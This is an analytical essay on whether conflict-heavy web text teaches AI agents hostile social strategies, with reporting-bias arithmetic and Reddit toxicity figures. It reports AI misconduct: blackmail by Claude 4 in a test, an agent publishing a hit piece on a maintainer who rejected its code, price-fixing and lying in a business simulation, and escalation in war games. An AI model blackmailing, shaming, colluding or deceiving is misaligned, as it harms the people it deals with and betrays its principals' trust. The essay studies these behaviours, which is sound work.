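# Overrepresented conflict in web text and the social strategies AI agents learn

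## Conflict scripts, training text and two ways a record can mislead

When a landlord refuses to return a deposit, the tenant can let the money go, ask again with photographs of the clean flat, or appeal to a tribunal. She can also post the landlord's name and the story where other tenants will read it, or persuade those tenants to post together until he pays. Most adults know all of these responses, including the ones they have never tried, because they have seen other people use them or have read about them.

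Posting the landlord's name is a small example of *public shaming*, which means exposing a named person or organisation to general condemnation to punish them or change their conduct. Once the tenants organise, it becomes a *pressure campaign*, a coordinated effort to make a target give way by threatening its reputation, income or peace.

Language models, the programs behind AI assistants, learn the same replies from text. Developers now give some models tools such as email accounts, code repositories and blogs, and let them work with little supervision. These models are called *agents*, and they meet refusals too, such as when a software project rejects their code or a supplier declines a refund. An agent's *social strategy* is its usual way of getting what it seeks from others, such as conceding, persuading, escalating or exposing. The *written record* may influence that strategy. It consists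 of all the text about disputes that could be used to train a model, from news and forums to blogs and fiction. The record may contain too many fights and too few quiet settlements, and it may make fighting look more effective than it is. Whether agents learn either distortion is a separate question.

### Scripts for meals and for quarrels

The idea of a script comes from 1970s AI research on programs that understand stories. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank (1975) defined a script as a "predetermined causal chain" giving the normal order of events in a familiar situation. His main example was a restaurant visit from the customer's side. This script has roles (customer, waitress, chef, cashier), a reason for going, and four scenes in which each action makes the next one possible. Words such as "diner", or a state such as hunger, activate the script, and a reader who knows it can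 fill in what a story leaves out.

Script theory included complaints from the start. In one of Schank's sample stories, John finds his hamburger tasteless and asks the waitress to yell at the chef. The restaurant script doesn't include this request, so Schank assigned it to a smaller script for complaining, which can attach to any script about an organisation's services.

A *conflict script* is a familiar sequence of moves in a dispute, such as grievance, public accusation, crowd support and surrender. This one has roles (the wronged party, the target and the audience), an entry condition (someone has refused or injured someone else) and a usual result (the target gives way). Peaceful sequences, such as grievance, second request and compromise, are also conflict scripts.

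Schank distinguished scripts, which people simply follow, from plans, which they have to work out in unfamiliar situations. In his worked example, which is close to the tenant's case, A wants something that B controls. A can ask, give a reason, offer a favour, offer an object in exchange, threaten, steal or overpower B. The choice depends on whether B wants or fears anything, whether A is honest and whether A is stronger. Each option also has its own conditions. A threat, for example, works only if B fears what A threatens. In *Plans*, a later treatment, Schank and Abelson expected people to have scripts for situations they meet often and to fall back on planning elsewhere. Their imagined examples included what to do when a teacher announces a grade of B and when a policeman pulls a driver over.

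A person may make the same threat after weighing the options, or because it comes next in a sequence they have met many times. Schank thought that children acquire scripts through repeated association. If reading about a situation counts as meeting it, how often a sequence appears in text could affect which scripts a reader has ready.

Psychologists soon tested whether people share such sequences. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked Stanford students to list the ordinary actions in activities such as eating at a restaurant. Of the 730 actions mentioned for the restaurant, only four were given by just one student. But when the instructions asked for a "completely common, boring story" about a lecture or a doctor's visit, students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures or describe the frustration of waiting for the doctor, so the researchers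 had to reword the task. In another experiment, 24 students read accounts of routine activities with small interruptions, such as a menu in unreadable French or the wrong dish arriving. They later recalled 53% of the interruptions and 38% of the routine actions.

The experiments are relevant to how events become text, because people left out the routine and kept what went wrong. However, a wrong dish is very different from a public feud, and students in a laboratory differ from people writing for newspapers or forums. In *What Makes SAM Run?*, a paper from the same period on a story-understanding program, Lehnert gives a plausible reason for leaving out the routine: people are seldom conscious of a script's actions while they perform them.

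Early programs used scripts written by hand, so gaps in the record didn't affect them. Researchers later turned to statistical systems that learn scripts from text, and these systems can also learn the text's omissions. *Using Sentence-Level LSTM Language Models for Script Inference* (2016) describes the handwritten scripts as brittle and surveys systems that infer likely events from text. *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021) tests pretrained language models by prompting them in plain English to produce whole event sequences, such as the steps of baking a cake.

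### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Developers build a modern model in stages. In the first and largest, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict how a document continues from its opening. It does this over an enormous amount of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its internal numbers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that to continue a forum thread well, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, styles and tempers. If the thread is a quarrel, the model improves by correctly predicting the next message, whether that is an insult or an apology. Pretraining produces a *base model*, which can continue a tenant's complaint as either the tenant or the landlord.

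*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model by rewarding helpful, accurate replies from the Assistant and discouraging harmful ones.

A model needs further training to act through tools. It writes a command in a set format, ordinary software runs the command (sending an email or searching files, for example), and the model uses the resulting text to write its next command. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), researchers fine-tuned an open model on examples of such work. For a smaller model, they added reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

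Many developers now insert a *midtraining* stage between pretraining and post-training. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) published NVIDIA's full recipe in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*. They note that pretraining text usually contains almost no agent interactions. In their blend, 10% of the training tokens (the word fragments that models read) come from records of agents at work, which teach habits such as using tools over many steps and recovering from failures. *MidTool* (2026) similarly attributes strong agent behaviour to a good base model plus midtraining, not to post-training alone. The NVIDIA records leave a gap in social strategy because they cover programming, terminal use, search and general tool use. What an agent knows about handling a person who has just refused it therefore probably comes largely from human text and whatever post-training added.

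That human text is a selection from the written record. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, reports more than ten trillion tokens of text. The text comes from Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), the company's own web crawler, licensed and other private datasets, users who allow it, printed works, and other models' output. The summary names five types of crawled source, which are technical documentation, open-source software, reference sites, document-sharing sites and mathematics sites. The crawler respects paywalls and password protection, so it misses some journalism and closed forums. It also misses disputes that people settled by telephone or in a private letter, because these never had a public page. The developers then clean this text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists deduplication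 (removing repeated text) and classification among its methods.

### Frequency skew and success skew

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. For conflict scripts it comes in two kinds, and a record can have either without the other. *Frequency skew* is bias about how often people use a tactic, and *success skew* is bias about how often the tactic works when they use it.

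An example with invented numbers shows how a record can mislead in two ways. Suppose 1,000 disputes take place. People handle 950 quietly and get what they want in 60% of those. Writers cover 1% of the quiet disputes, regardless of how they end. In the other 50, someone resorts to public shaming, which succeeds 10% of the time. Writers cover 80% of the successful shamings and 10% of the failed ones.

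| Invented example | Handled quietly | Public shaming |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 950 | 50 |
| Successes | 570 | 5 |
| Failures | 380 | 45 |
| Successes in the written record | 5.7 | 4 |
| Failures in the written record | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| All disputes in the written record | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| True success rate | 60% | 10% |
| Success rate in the written record | 60% | 47% |

Shaming accounts for 5% of the disputes but 8.5 of the 18 that are written about, or about 47%, which is the frequency skew. The success skew is that 4 of those 8.5 shamings succeed, also about 47%, when the true rate is 10%. The two 47% figures match only by coincidence. Quiet handling has no success skew, because writers in the example cover its successes and failures at the same low rate. A careful reader of this record would still conclude that quiet handling works more often, but would put its lead at 13 percentage points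 instead of 50.

The general rule for a tactic's success rate in the record is:

apparent success = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Here s is the true success rate, and a and b are the shares of successes and failures that someone writes about. For shaming in the example, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. The rule is easier to see in odds. The true odds of success are 1 to 9, and writers are eight times as likely to cover a success as a failure, so the odds in the record are 8 to 9. The apparent rate depends only on s and the ratio of a to b. If writers covered every success and every failure, or one in a thousand of each, the apparent rate would equal the true one.

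Swapping a and b means that writers cover 10% of the successes and 80% of the failures. This is plausible because a failed campaign can make a good story, especially if it rebounds on the people who started it, while a target that gives way may insist on silence. The apparent success rate then falls to about 1.4%, well below the true 10%. The frequency skew gets worse, with shaming rising to 79% of the written disputes. A reader could therefore see a great deal of public shaming in the record and conclude that it almost never works. The direction of the success skew has to be measured separately, because it can't be inferred from the amount of conflict in the text.

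Counting outcomes in the text doesn't reveal s either. An apparent success rate of 47% could reflect a true rate of 10% if writers are eight times as likely to report a success as a failure, or 88% if they are eight times as likely to report a failure. To find s, researchers need a set of disputes collected without regard to whether anyone wrote about them. Even then, comparing tactics requires care, because people often go public only after asking has failed, so the cases where they go public tend to be harder.

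Retelling has the same effect as a higher reporting rate. If ten writers retell each successful shaming that reaches the record, while each failure gets one account, 90% of the texts will describe a success. The formula applies here if a and b stand for the average number of texts per success and per failure. Deduplication only partly corrects for this. It usually matches wording, so it can remove copies of one news agency report but will tend to leave ten separately written accounts of the same boycott.

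Developers' choices can also skew the data. The largest source in the NVIDIA blend, at about 41%, is proposed code changes, with discussion of them where available. Singhal and colleagues kept only proposals that a project had accepted, which makes sense for teaching a model to write good code. But as a record of how people get proposals accepted, the data has b equal to zero, so the formula returns 100% for any tactic that ever worked. For example, a contributor who badgered the reviewers appears in such data only if the project accepted the change.

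### Knowing a script, believing it and acting on it

The arithmetic describes only the record. How much of it carries over to a model depends on what "carries over" means and on whether models copy the frequencies of text or correct for them, which researchers have measured in other domains.

A model *knows* a conflict script if it can recognise or continue the sequence. For example, given a grievance and a public accusation, it can write the crowd's reaction. It *believes* that the script works if it rates the tactic as likely to succeed when asked for the chances or for advice. It *acts* on the script if it makes those moves itself when someone obstructs its task. Each needs a different test. A persuasive short story about a boycott, for instance, is evidence only of knowledge.

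Frequency skew most directly affects knowledge and which script comes to mind first, while success skew affects beliefs about a script's results. Bower and colleagues describe how a planner would use scripts, by searching memory for one whose normal result matches the present goal and then trying to bring about its entry conditions. On that account, if a record overstates how often targets surrender, the planner learns the wrong normal result and chooses the script for a false reason.

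An agent's actions can differ from both the scripts it has learned and its estimate of how likely conflict is. Bower and colleagues mention a guest at a state dinner who has no script in memory and follows the protocol by copying the neighbours. An agent might likewise escalate because the thread in front of it is already hostile, whatever odds of conflict it would estimate. The more familiar case is knowing a script without acting on it, as crime novelists do with murder. Marks and colleagues regard the Assistant as one of many characters that a base model can simulate, and see post-training as refining that character. On this view, a model may hold every hostile script on the web and still produce an Assistant that uses none of them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the argument, compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning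 to play a bully in a school play. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and post-training does not reach every situation. Anthropic researchers attributed Claude 4's choice of blackmail in a test scenario largely to gaps in the safety training, which left the model to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

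## Three views of what agents take from written conflict

Anthropic explains the blackmail by tracing an agent's hostility to pretraining. Other researchers have found that trained assistants judge people more kindly than people do, and still others have found that a few lines of instruction can make the same model harsh or mild. These accounts suggest three different views of what agents take from the written record, which this section calls the inheritance view, the replacement view and the situation view, respectively.

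None of the researchers named below holds any of these views in full. They studied blackmail tests, judgements of motive, war games, bargaining and a social network for AI agents. The numbered premises combine their claims about those subjects, and the conclusion about disputes at the end of each list goes beyond those claims.

### Inheritance: agents take over the skew

On the inheritance view, an agent escalates because its training text contained so much escalation.

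1. Writers dwell on conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a study of war games played by language models, suggests that scholars of international relations mostly analyse how nations escalate and pay less attention to how they de-escalate.
2. Pretraining turns reported patterns into expectations. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call the result an "alignment prior", meaning the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. They changed that mix by adding documents about AI systems to the training text.
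3. Post-training reaches only some of the situations that agents meet. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, according to Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, the vast majority of its training in good conduct was ordinary chat without tools.
4. Where that training is thin, the model falls back on its expectations. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude took the blackmail test for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as its pretraining had led it to expect of an AI in such a story.
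5. An agent in an unfamiliar dispute will therefore escalate more often than it would if its text had shown how most disputes end.

Tice and Kutasov both worked with text in which the characters are AI systems, but the written record of disputes is mostly about humans, so applying their findings to that record is a weak step in the argument. Marks and colleagues suggest how text about humans could affect an AI's behaviour. They describe a Claude model running a vending business that told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. They attribute such slips to the many human characters in pretraining text, which the model draws on when it portrays the Assistant. They also warn that a model might come to portray the Assistant as resentful of mistreatment, and that this could lead to sabotage. If human grievance in text can influence how a model portrays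 the Assistant, accounts of what aggrieved people do next are relevant to agents.

War games offer some support for the idea that hostility comes from pretraining. In the 2024 study, eight agents ran imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, recount that the base version of GPT-4 escalated more than the other models. It was also the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. But this is one base model, and the 2024 study presents its explanation from the scholarly literature as a hypothesis for others to test.

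Results from newer models have not settled the matter. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), losing models never chose even a symbolic concession, and they de-escalated only by becoming less aggressive. The study suggests that models may learn from training to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they reason as if any concession would ruin their reputation. A written record full of defiant leaders could produce either pattern, but so could a game that puts a model in charge of a nuclear arsenal.

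### Replacement: post-training makes agents milder than people

Holders of the replacement view can grant that pretraining text is full of quarrels. They put the weight on what developers do afterwards.

1. Developers reward replies that human raters approve of, and raters approve of cooperation, fairness and tact. People's own conduct is different. As Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, point out, people in strategic situations bluff and retaliate.
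2. The training changes what a model expects of others as well as how it behaves. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found that assistants credit a whistleblower with kinder motives than human readers do.
3. Agents seldom answer hostility with hostility. On MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, found that agents mostly left hostile comments unanswered.
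4. The typical errors of an agent in a dispute are therefore to assume good faith for too long and to drop a justified claim too soon.

Shapira and colleagues provide the broadest evidence for the claim about expectations. They compared 120 pairs of models, each with a base model and a post-trained model from the same developer. They tested the models on 10,050 decisions by human players in multi-round games: dividing money, haggling over a price, deciding whether to trust a seller, and playing repeated two-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model the record of a game up to a human choice and measured the probability it assigned to each option. The base model predicted the human choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

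The result reversed when players had no shared history. Post-trained models did better on one-shot games, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards how people ought to behave. This works fairly well until players have reason to return a favour or retaliate.

The finding is about what models expect, and it doesn't show whether those expectations are skewed. The researchers scored each model by correlation, which measures how well it ranks decisions and ignores any constant error. A base model that overestimated the chance of retaliation by the same amount everywhere would have received the same score as one that didn't. Base models may therefore better predict when people turn hostile and still expect too much hostility overall.

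Wu and Shi cannot attribute the charity to post-training, because their comparison with the matching base model was uninformative. The effect of later training is easier to see on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that after the company revised its safety training, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely. People who hold the replacement view can take this as a sign that the thin patches are temporary.

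### Situation: roles and rewards choose the script

In early 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published an attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he reads the agent's personality file and finds a plain description of a character "primed for drama", with no trick to defeat its safety training. The situation view generalises from cases like his.

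1. Pretraining teaches a model hostile and peaceful scripts alike, and post-training leaves both available. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others which found that the Assistant lies near one end of a range of characters already present in the base model, and that emotional conversations can move a model away from that end.
2. Roles and instructions select among the scripts. Shambaugh's attacker is one example. In a contest run by Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, entrants' written instructions turned a single model into warm negotiators and dominant ones.
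3. Goals and rewards select among them too. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, asked to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations.
4. What an agent does in a dispute therefore depends mainly on the part it has been given and on what pays, and only slightly on how much conflict its training text contained.

Elbaum and Panter directly tested the claim about instructions. They reran a simplified version of the 2024 war game with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, and scored each nation's actions from -2 for moves such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. The average score with the original instructions was 6.37. Adding a roughly 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by 8%. Asking the model to write private thoughts on how to balance its objectives against the risk of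 provoking others lowered it by 28%. Asking for private thoughts on de-escalation lowered it by 57%, to 2.76.

Asking the model to consider de-escalation made a large difference, while giving it a summary of facts about escalation made little. The model may already have had peaceful scripts but needed prompting to use them. The nations still escalated somewhat over the 14 days under every version of the instructions.

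Another of their results is evidence against a strong form of inheritance. The researchers lowered the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. At the lowest setting, where it almost always picks the most likely word, escalation fell by 48%. If violent escalation had been the model's most likely output, lowering the temperature should have produced more of it. Much of the violence in this model therefore came from unlikely choices, though the base version of GPT-4 might have behaved differently.

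### How the views fit together

A model could inherit its scripts, learn in post-training which character to play by default, and take its cue from the situation about when to depart from the default. This is close to the account that Marks and colleagues give. In simplified form:

chance of escalating = sum over characters of (weight of the character × chance that this character escalates)

The written record determines much of the second factor, while post-training and the situation mostly change the weights.

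Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has only two characters available, a tactful assistant who escalates in 1% of disputes and an aggrieved campaigner. The campaigner escalates in 60% of disputes in skewed text and 30% in balanced text. An ordinary prompt gives the campaigner a weight of 2%, and a combative personality file raises that to 50%.

| Chance that the agent escalates | Skewed text | Balanced text |
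|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| Combative personality file | 30.5% | 15.5% |

The difference between the two kinds of text is 15 percentage points with the combative file but only 0.6 with the ordinary prompt, so a tester who used only the ordinary prompt might conclude that text hardly matters. Better text would halve the escalation under the combative file, but someone who varied only the prompt would attribute all the escalation to the prompt.

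The views are also hard to separate in real experiments. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models acted most aggressively when they played the United States or the United Kingdom. The assigned role changed the models' behavior, as the situation view requires, but the models presumably learned from text how those countries behave. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found more misconduct when the AI in a test scenario was not named Claude, though misconduct was still common under that name. The name is part of the situation, and it affects behavior because post-training associated it with good conduct.

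So the dispute is about size: which of these influences varies most, and matters most, in the disputes that agents really meet.

### Where their predictions differ

Five points separate the views.

| Point | Inheritance | Replacement | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record skewed in frequency? | Yes, and heavily | Perhaps, but post-training hides the effect | Perhaps, but a model can learn even rare scripts |
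| Is it skewed in success? | Yes, so models overrate hostile tactics | Perhaps, but assistants underrate hostile tactics anyway | Perhaps, but the details of a case outweigh it |
| Do models correct for skew? | Too little, so they expect too much conflict | Too much, so they expect too little | It depends on the question and the facts supplied |
| Do tendencies from text reach action? | Yes, where later training is thin | Seldom, and agents withdraw instead | Only when a role or goal calls for them |
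| Does feedback correct them? | Slowly, and not fully | Yes, but approval from raters pushes agents too far towards mildness | Only where peaceful conduct pays |

Of the three views, only the inheritance view requires *frequency skew*. The remark about international relations used to support it is an impression of one literature, not based on any count. Even a large skew would not establish the view, because whom the text shows behaving badly may matter more than the overall share of conflict. Tice and colleagues changed their models' choices by adding documents about AI systems that made up only about 1% of the training text.

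*Success skew* matters to only one version of the inheritance view. An agent that escalates from habit may do so whether or not it expects hostile tactics to work. If it escalates because it expects to win, the text it learned from must make those tactics look more successful than they are. Text that made them look less successful would produce agents that are too timid. None of the work behind the inheritance view measured how successful hostile tactics look in text. On the replacement view, an assistant should rate these tactics as less likely to succeed than its own base model does. The situation view implies that a single success rate is a poor guide anyway. In Vaccaro's contest, warm negotiators closed more deals, while dominant ones took more from the deals they closed.

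To test whether models *correct for skew*, researchers can ask base and post-trained models how often some kind of dispute turns hostile and compare the answers with a known rate. Inheritance predicts answers that are too high at both stages. Replacement predicts that post-training pushes answers below the known rate. The situation view predicts that answers vary more with the wording than with the stage of training. Two existing results conflict on this last prediction. Shapira and colleagues tried prompts that assigned a selfish or an emotional character, among others, but wording had little effect, and base models still won well over 90% of those comparisons. Wu and Shi's model, however, almost never gave a malicious motive unprompted but readily gave one when a single added sentence supplied a grudge.

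The question of whether *tendencies from text reach action* is the hardest one for the replacement view as it stands. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested seven families of small open models. Copies of each model played one another for 200 rounds in games where cooperating lowers the individual's payoff but benefits the group. Post-trained models cooperated less than their base models. In one game, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. Under the payoffs most favourable to giving, and when players could see the last forty rounds, base models gave 54% of the time and fully post-trained models 12%.

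The gap probably overstates how generous the base models were, because their rate stayed between 53% and 54% as giving became less worthwhile, about what random choice would produce. Chance does not explain everything, though. In another game, where one volunteer could benefit everyone, base models volunteered 81% of the time when they had to give up little and 70% when they had to give up more. Post-trained models volunteered less throughout. Withholding help is also very different from attacking someone. The result contradicts the idea that post-training makes agents charitable, but is compatible with it making them withdraw.

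The refusal to concede in *AI Arms and Influence* is harder to reconcile with replacement, because those models had extensive post-training, but it doesn't show which of the other two views is right. One model rarely crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in open-ended scenarios (17%), which suggests sensitivity to the situation. Claude, however, escalated to about the same level in both of the study's conditions. A cleaner test would keep the role and the post-training fixed and change only the training text. Tice and colleagues did this with documents about AI, but a test of this question would need documents about people in disputes.

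*Feedback* can come from a developer's training signal or from what happens during the dispute. For the training signal, some evidence supports the inheritance view. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that started out better behaved than others remained so through reinforcement learning, and initial hostility might persist in the same way. However, when Tice and colleagues gave a model extra examples of misbehaving AI, it was better behaved after post-training than the ordinary model, so a bad start does not always persist.

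Seeing more of the other side's past conduct may not make agents more cooperative either. When Liu and colleagues showed players forty past rounds instead of two, cooperation fell by about 11 percentage points in the fully post-trained models and by about 1 point in the base models. This is what we would expect under the replacement view if the agents tend to withdraw. Given identical records, the models also chose differently depending on whether the prompt described a final round or possible future interaction, as the situation view predicts.

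On the situation view, feedback can also make matters worse. Feng and colleagues found that agents on MoltBook posted more after other agents upvoted them, so a site that rewards outrage could lead agents to post more of it. Private disputes have a related problem, because the agent sees only the result of the tactic it chose. If a tenant's agent names the landlord in public and the deposit arrives the next day, the agent has evidence that exposure works but can't tell whether a second polite request would have worked too.

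## How much open conflict web text and training corpora contain

The inheritance view depends on frequency skew, but the researchers whose work supports it never counted conflict in text. Others have counted hostile comments on social media and harmful pages in training corpora. Their counts bear on the first link in the chain, from events to text, but measuring skew also requires knowing how often people actually fight, which none of these researchers recorded.

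### Who writes hostile text

*Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web* (Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues, 2018) examines 40 months of activity on Reddit, a website divided into communities by topic. The data include 1.8 billion comments in 36,000 communities. Fewer than 1% of communities started 74% of the conflicts, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%.

The study counted a link between two communities as a conflict only if the linking post was negative in tone and the link brought in more commenters from the first community than usual. In one case, a member of a conspiracy-theory community invited others to "come look at all the brainwashed idiots" in a community about documentaries. Of 137,113 links between communities, 22,075 drew extra commenters, and 1,809 of those came from negative posts, or 1.3% of all the links. The number is approximate because the program that judged tone agreed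 with human raters about 80% of the time. Quarrels within a single community don't count, so the 74% is a share of raids between communities, not of all the arguing on the site.

*Extracting Inter-community Conflicts in Reddit* (2018) defines conflict more loosely, using each community's own standards of behaviour. By that definition, 77.2% of conflicts ran in both directions, and most of those involving large communities were minor.

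Severely toxic comments also come from a small share of accounts. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022; the lead author is a different Kumar) scored Reddit comments from January 2020 to June 2021 with Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. The paper used a stricter "severe toxicity" score and called an account abusive if it ever posted a comment above 0.9. About 929,000 accounts did so, or 3.1% of the total. They wrote 33.3% of all comments, but most of their comments were harmless. Toxic comments made up only 0.8% of all comments on the site.

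On these figures, the average abusive account wrote about 600 comments in 18 months, and the average other account wrote about 39. In a corpus that samples Reddit by the comment, the abusive accounts' share of the comments is therefore more than ten times their share of all accounts. The extra comments include calm remarks as well as insults, so the corpus is skewed towards what these accounts write, and only partly towards conflict.

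Most people greatly overestimate how many users are abusive. *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025) reports three surveys of 1,090 Americans in all. Everyone except a control group guessed what share of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments, and the average guess was about 43%. Participants in the first survey also guessed that toxic accounts wrote 38% of all content, toxic or not, which was nearly right, but they were wrong about how many people wrote it. Participants in the second survey understood what "toxic" meant, since they sorted 20 sample comments much as Perspective had, yet all but eight of the 185 still guessed too high. In the third survey, people who learned the true figure after guessing saw less moral decline in their fellow citizens than the control group did, although they were no less cynical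 in general.

The size of the public's error depends on how hostile a comment must be to count. Lee and colleagues rescored the accounts at lower thresholds and compared each result with a pooled guess of 41.5%, slightly below the figure in their abstract.

| Severe-toxicity score needed | Accounts with at least one such comment | Guess divided by measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 13.4 |
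| 0.8 | 13.9% | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 1.3 |

At the lowest threshold, a third of accounts have posted something toxic, and the public's guess is only a quarter too high. The claim about a tiny minority therefore holds for severe abuse but not for milder rudeness. However, lower thresholds also flag more comments that aren't toxic. Deepak Kumar and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that, at a threshold of 0.5, only 56% of the flagged comments from abusive accounts were toxic, and only 19% of those from other accounts. The share of users who were openly abusive at least once in those 18 months is probably between 3% and 33%.

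The amount of abusive text matters more for a training corpus than the number of abusive people. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 for comments from abusive accounts raised the toxic share of all comments from 0.8% to 3.9%, though the higher figure includes false positives. Even by that count, about 96% of comments were free of obvious abuse.

### Likes, clicks and the supply of outrage

Readers reward some hostile text, which may lead people to write more of it. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues trained a program to recognise outrage in tweets and found that people who earned likes and shares for outrage later expressed more of it. The British Psychological Society (2021), in *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, describes this approval as a reward that teaches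 the habit. Outraged language is also shared more. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Brady's group that each word with both moral and emotional content increased a tweet's expected retweets by about 20%.

Readers also judge writers to be angrier than they were. *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (Brady, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports a field survey that asked Twitter authors how outraged they felt and asked other people to judge the authors' outrage from their messages. The observers consistently saw more outrage than the authors reported. Anyone who measures conflict in a corpus by asking readers how angry each message sounds could make the same error.

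The best evidence on news comes from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for each story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word brought about three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The negative words included "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which can describe an illness as well as a feud, so the experiments show a preference for bad news in general.

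Editors have long catered to that taste. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 review, describes how broadcast producers lead with crime and violence because such stories hold an audience. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) finds that the preference for negative news appears in what people share as well as in what they click.

All of this affects a training corpus less than a news feed. A feed may show one angry post to a million people, but a crawler that finds the post typically saves it once. Popularity changes the corpus only if writers notice what draws readers and produce more of it, or if other people write their own accounts of the same quarrel. Upworthy had a strong incentive to produce more negative headlines, but positive words still slightly outnumbered negative ones in its headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%.

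### Conversations that turn hostile and those that don't

The toxicity of online comments varied more by platform and topic than by decade. If rewards for outrage had steadily changed how people write, newer platforms should be much more hostile than older ones. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, compared about 500 million comments from eight platforms over 34 years, starting with Usenet discussion groups in 1989. They counted comments as toxic if they scored above 0.6 on Perspective's general toxicity scale, a much lower threshold than the one in the Reddit study. Most of their datasets were less than 10% toxic. The Usenet groups ranged from 5% to 9%, and the Twitter datasets were at 7% or 8%. Discussions of science on Reddit were at 1%, while news and politics on Voat, a site with little moderation, reached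 19%.

Avalle and colleagues also found that most active users had written at least one toxic comment. Their lower bar for calling a comment toxic explains much of the difference from the 3.1% on Reddit, and people who write a lot also have more chances to cross it. Users whose comments were overwhelmingly toxic were rare, between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

Longer online threads contained a higher share of toxic comments in nearly every dataset the researchers studied. But when they divided long threads into equal stretches, toxicity stayed about level from beginning to end, although many people expect online arguments to escalate into a *flame war*, an exchange of personal attacks. Longer threads may be more toxic because contentious subjects attract both more comments and more insults. People also left toxic and civil threads at much the same rate.

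Exchanges between pairs of Reddit accounts seldom turned into flame wars either. Deepak Kumar and colleagues found that 95.6% of toxic encounters between two accounts were never repeated. The recipient replied in 47% of cases. When the recipient also had a record of abuse, the reply was toxic about 23% of the time. The other recipients, by the study's definition, never posted a toxic comment. At most, about one toxic encounter in nine led to an attack in return, although the strict threshold will have missed some milder insults.

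More than half of the recipients therefore let the insult pass, which a record of conversations can hide. Someone who reads an insult and closes the page has settled the matter peacefully, but the recorded exchange ends with the insult. A model that learns to continue threads gets many examples of angry replies and of polite ones, while the decision to ignore a provocation appears only as a missing message.

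Srijan Kumar and colleagues found that after one online community raided another, members of the raided community tended to take part less, while the raiders became more active there. Participation fell less where defenders replied directly to the attackers and used more angry words. In this case, the text may show hostile replies succeeding because they did succeed. But this is only a correlation, and communities with loyal members may be more likely both to fight back and to survive.

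### From web crawl to training corpus

Developers discard most of the web before training. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) followed common practice for open corpora, starting with 1.64 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. Removing junk pages and duplicates left 200 billion tokens, or 12%. To train each model, they then selected about 30 billion tokens, under 2% of the original text. In some cases they used a quality filter, a small program that scores every page and keeps the best. Even a strong skew toward conflict in the raw web could shrink, grow or change form during this process.

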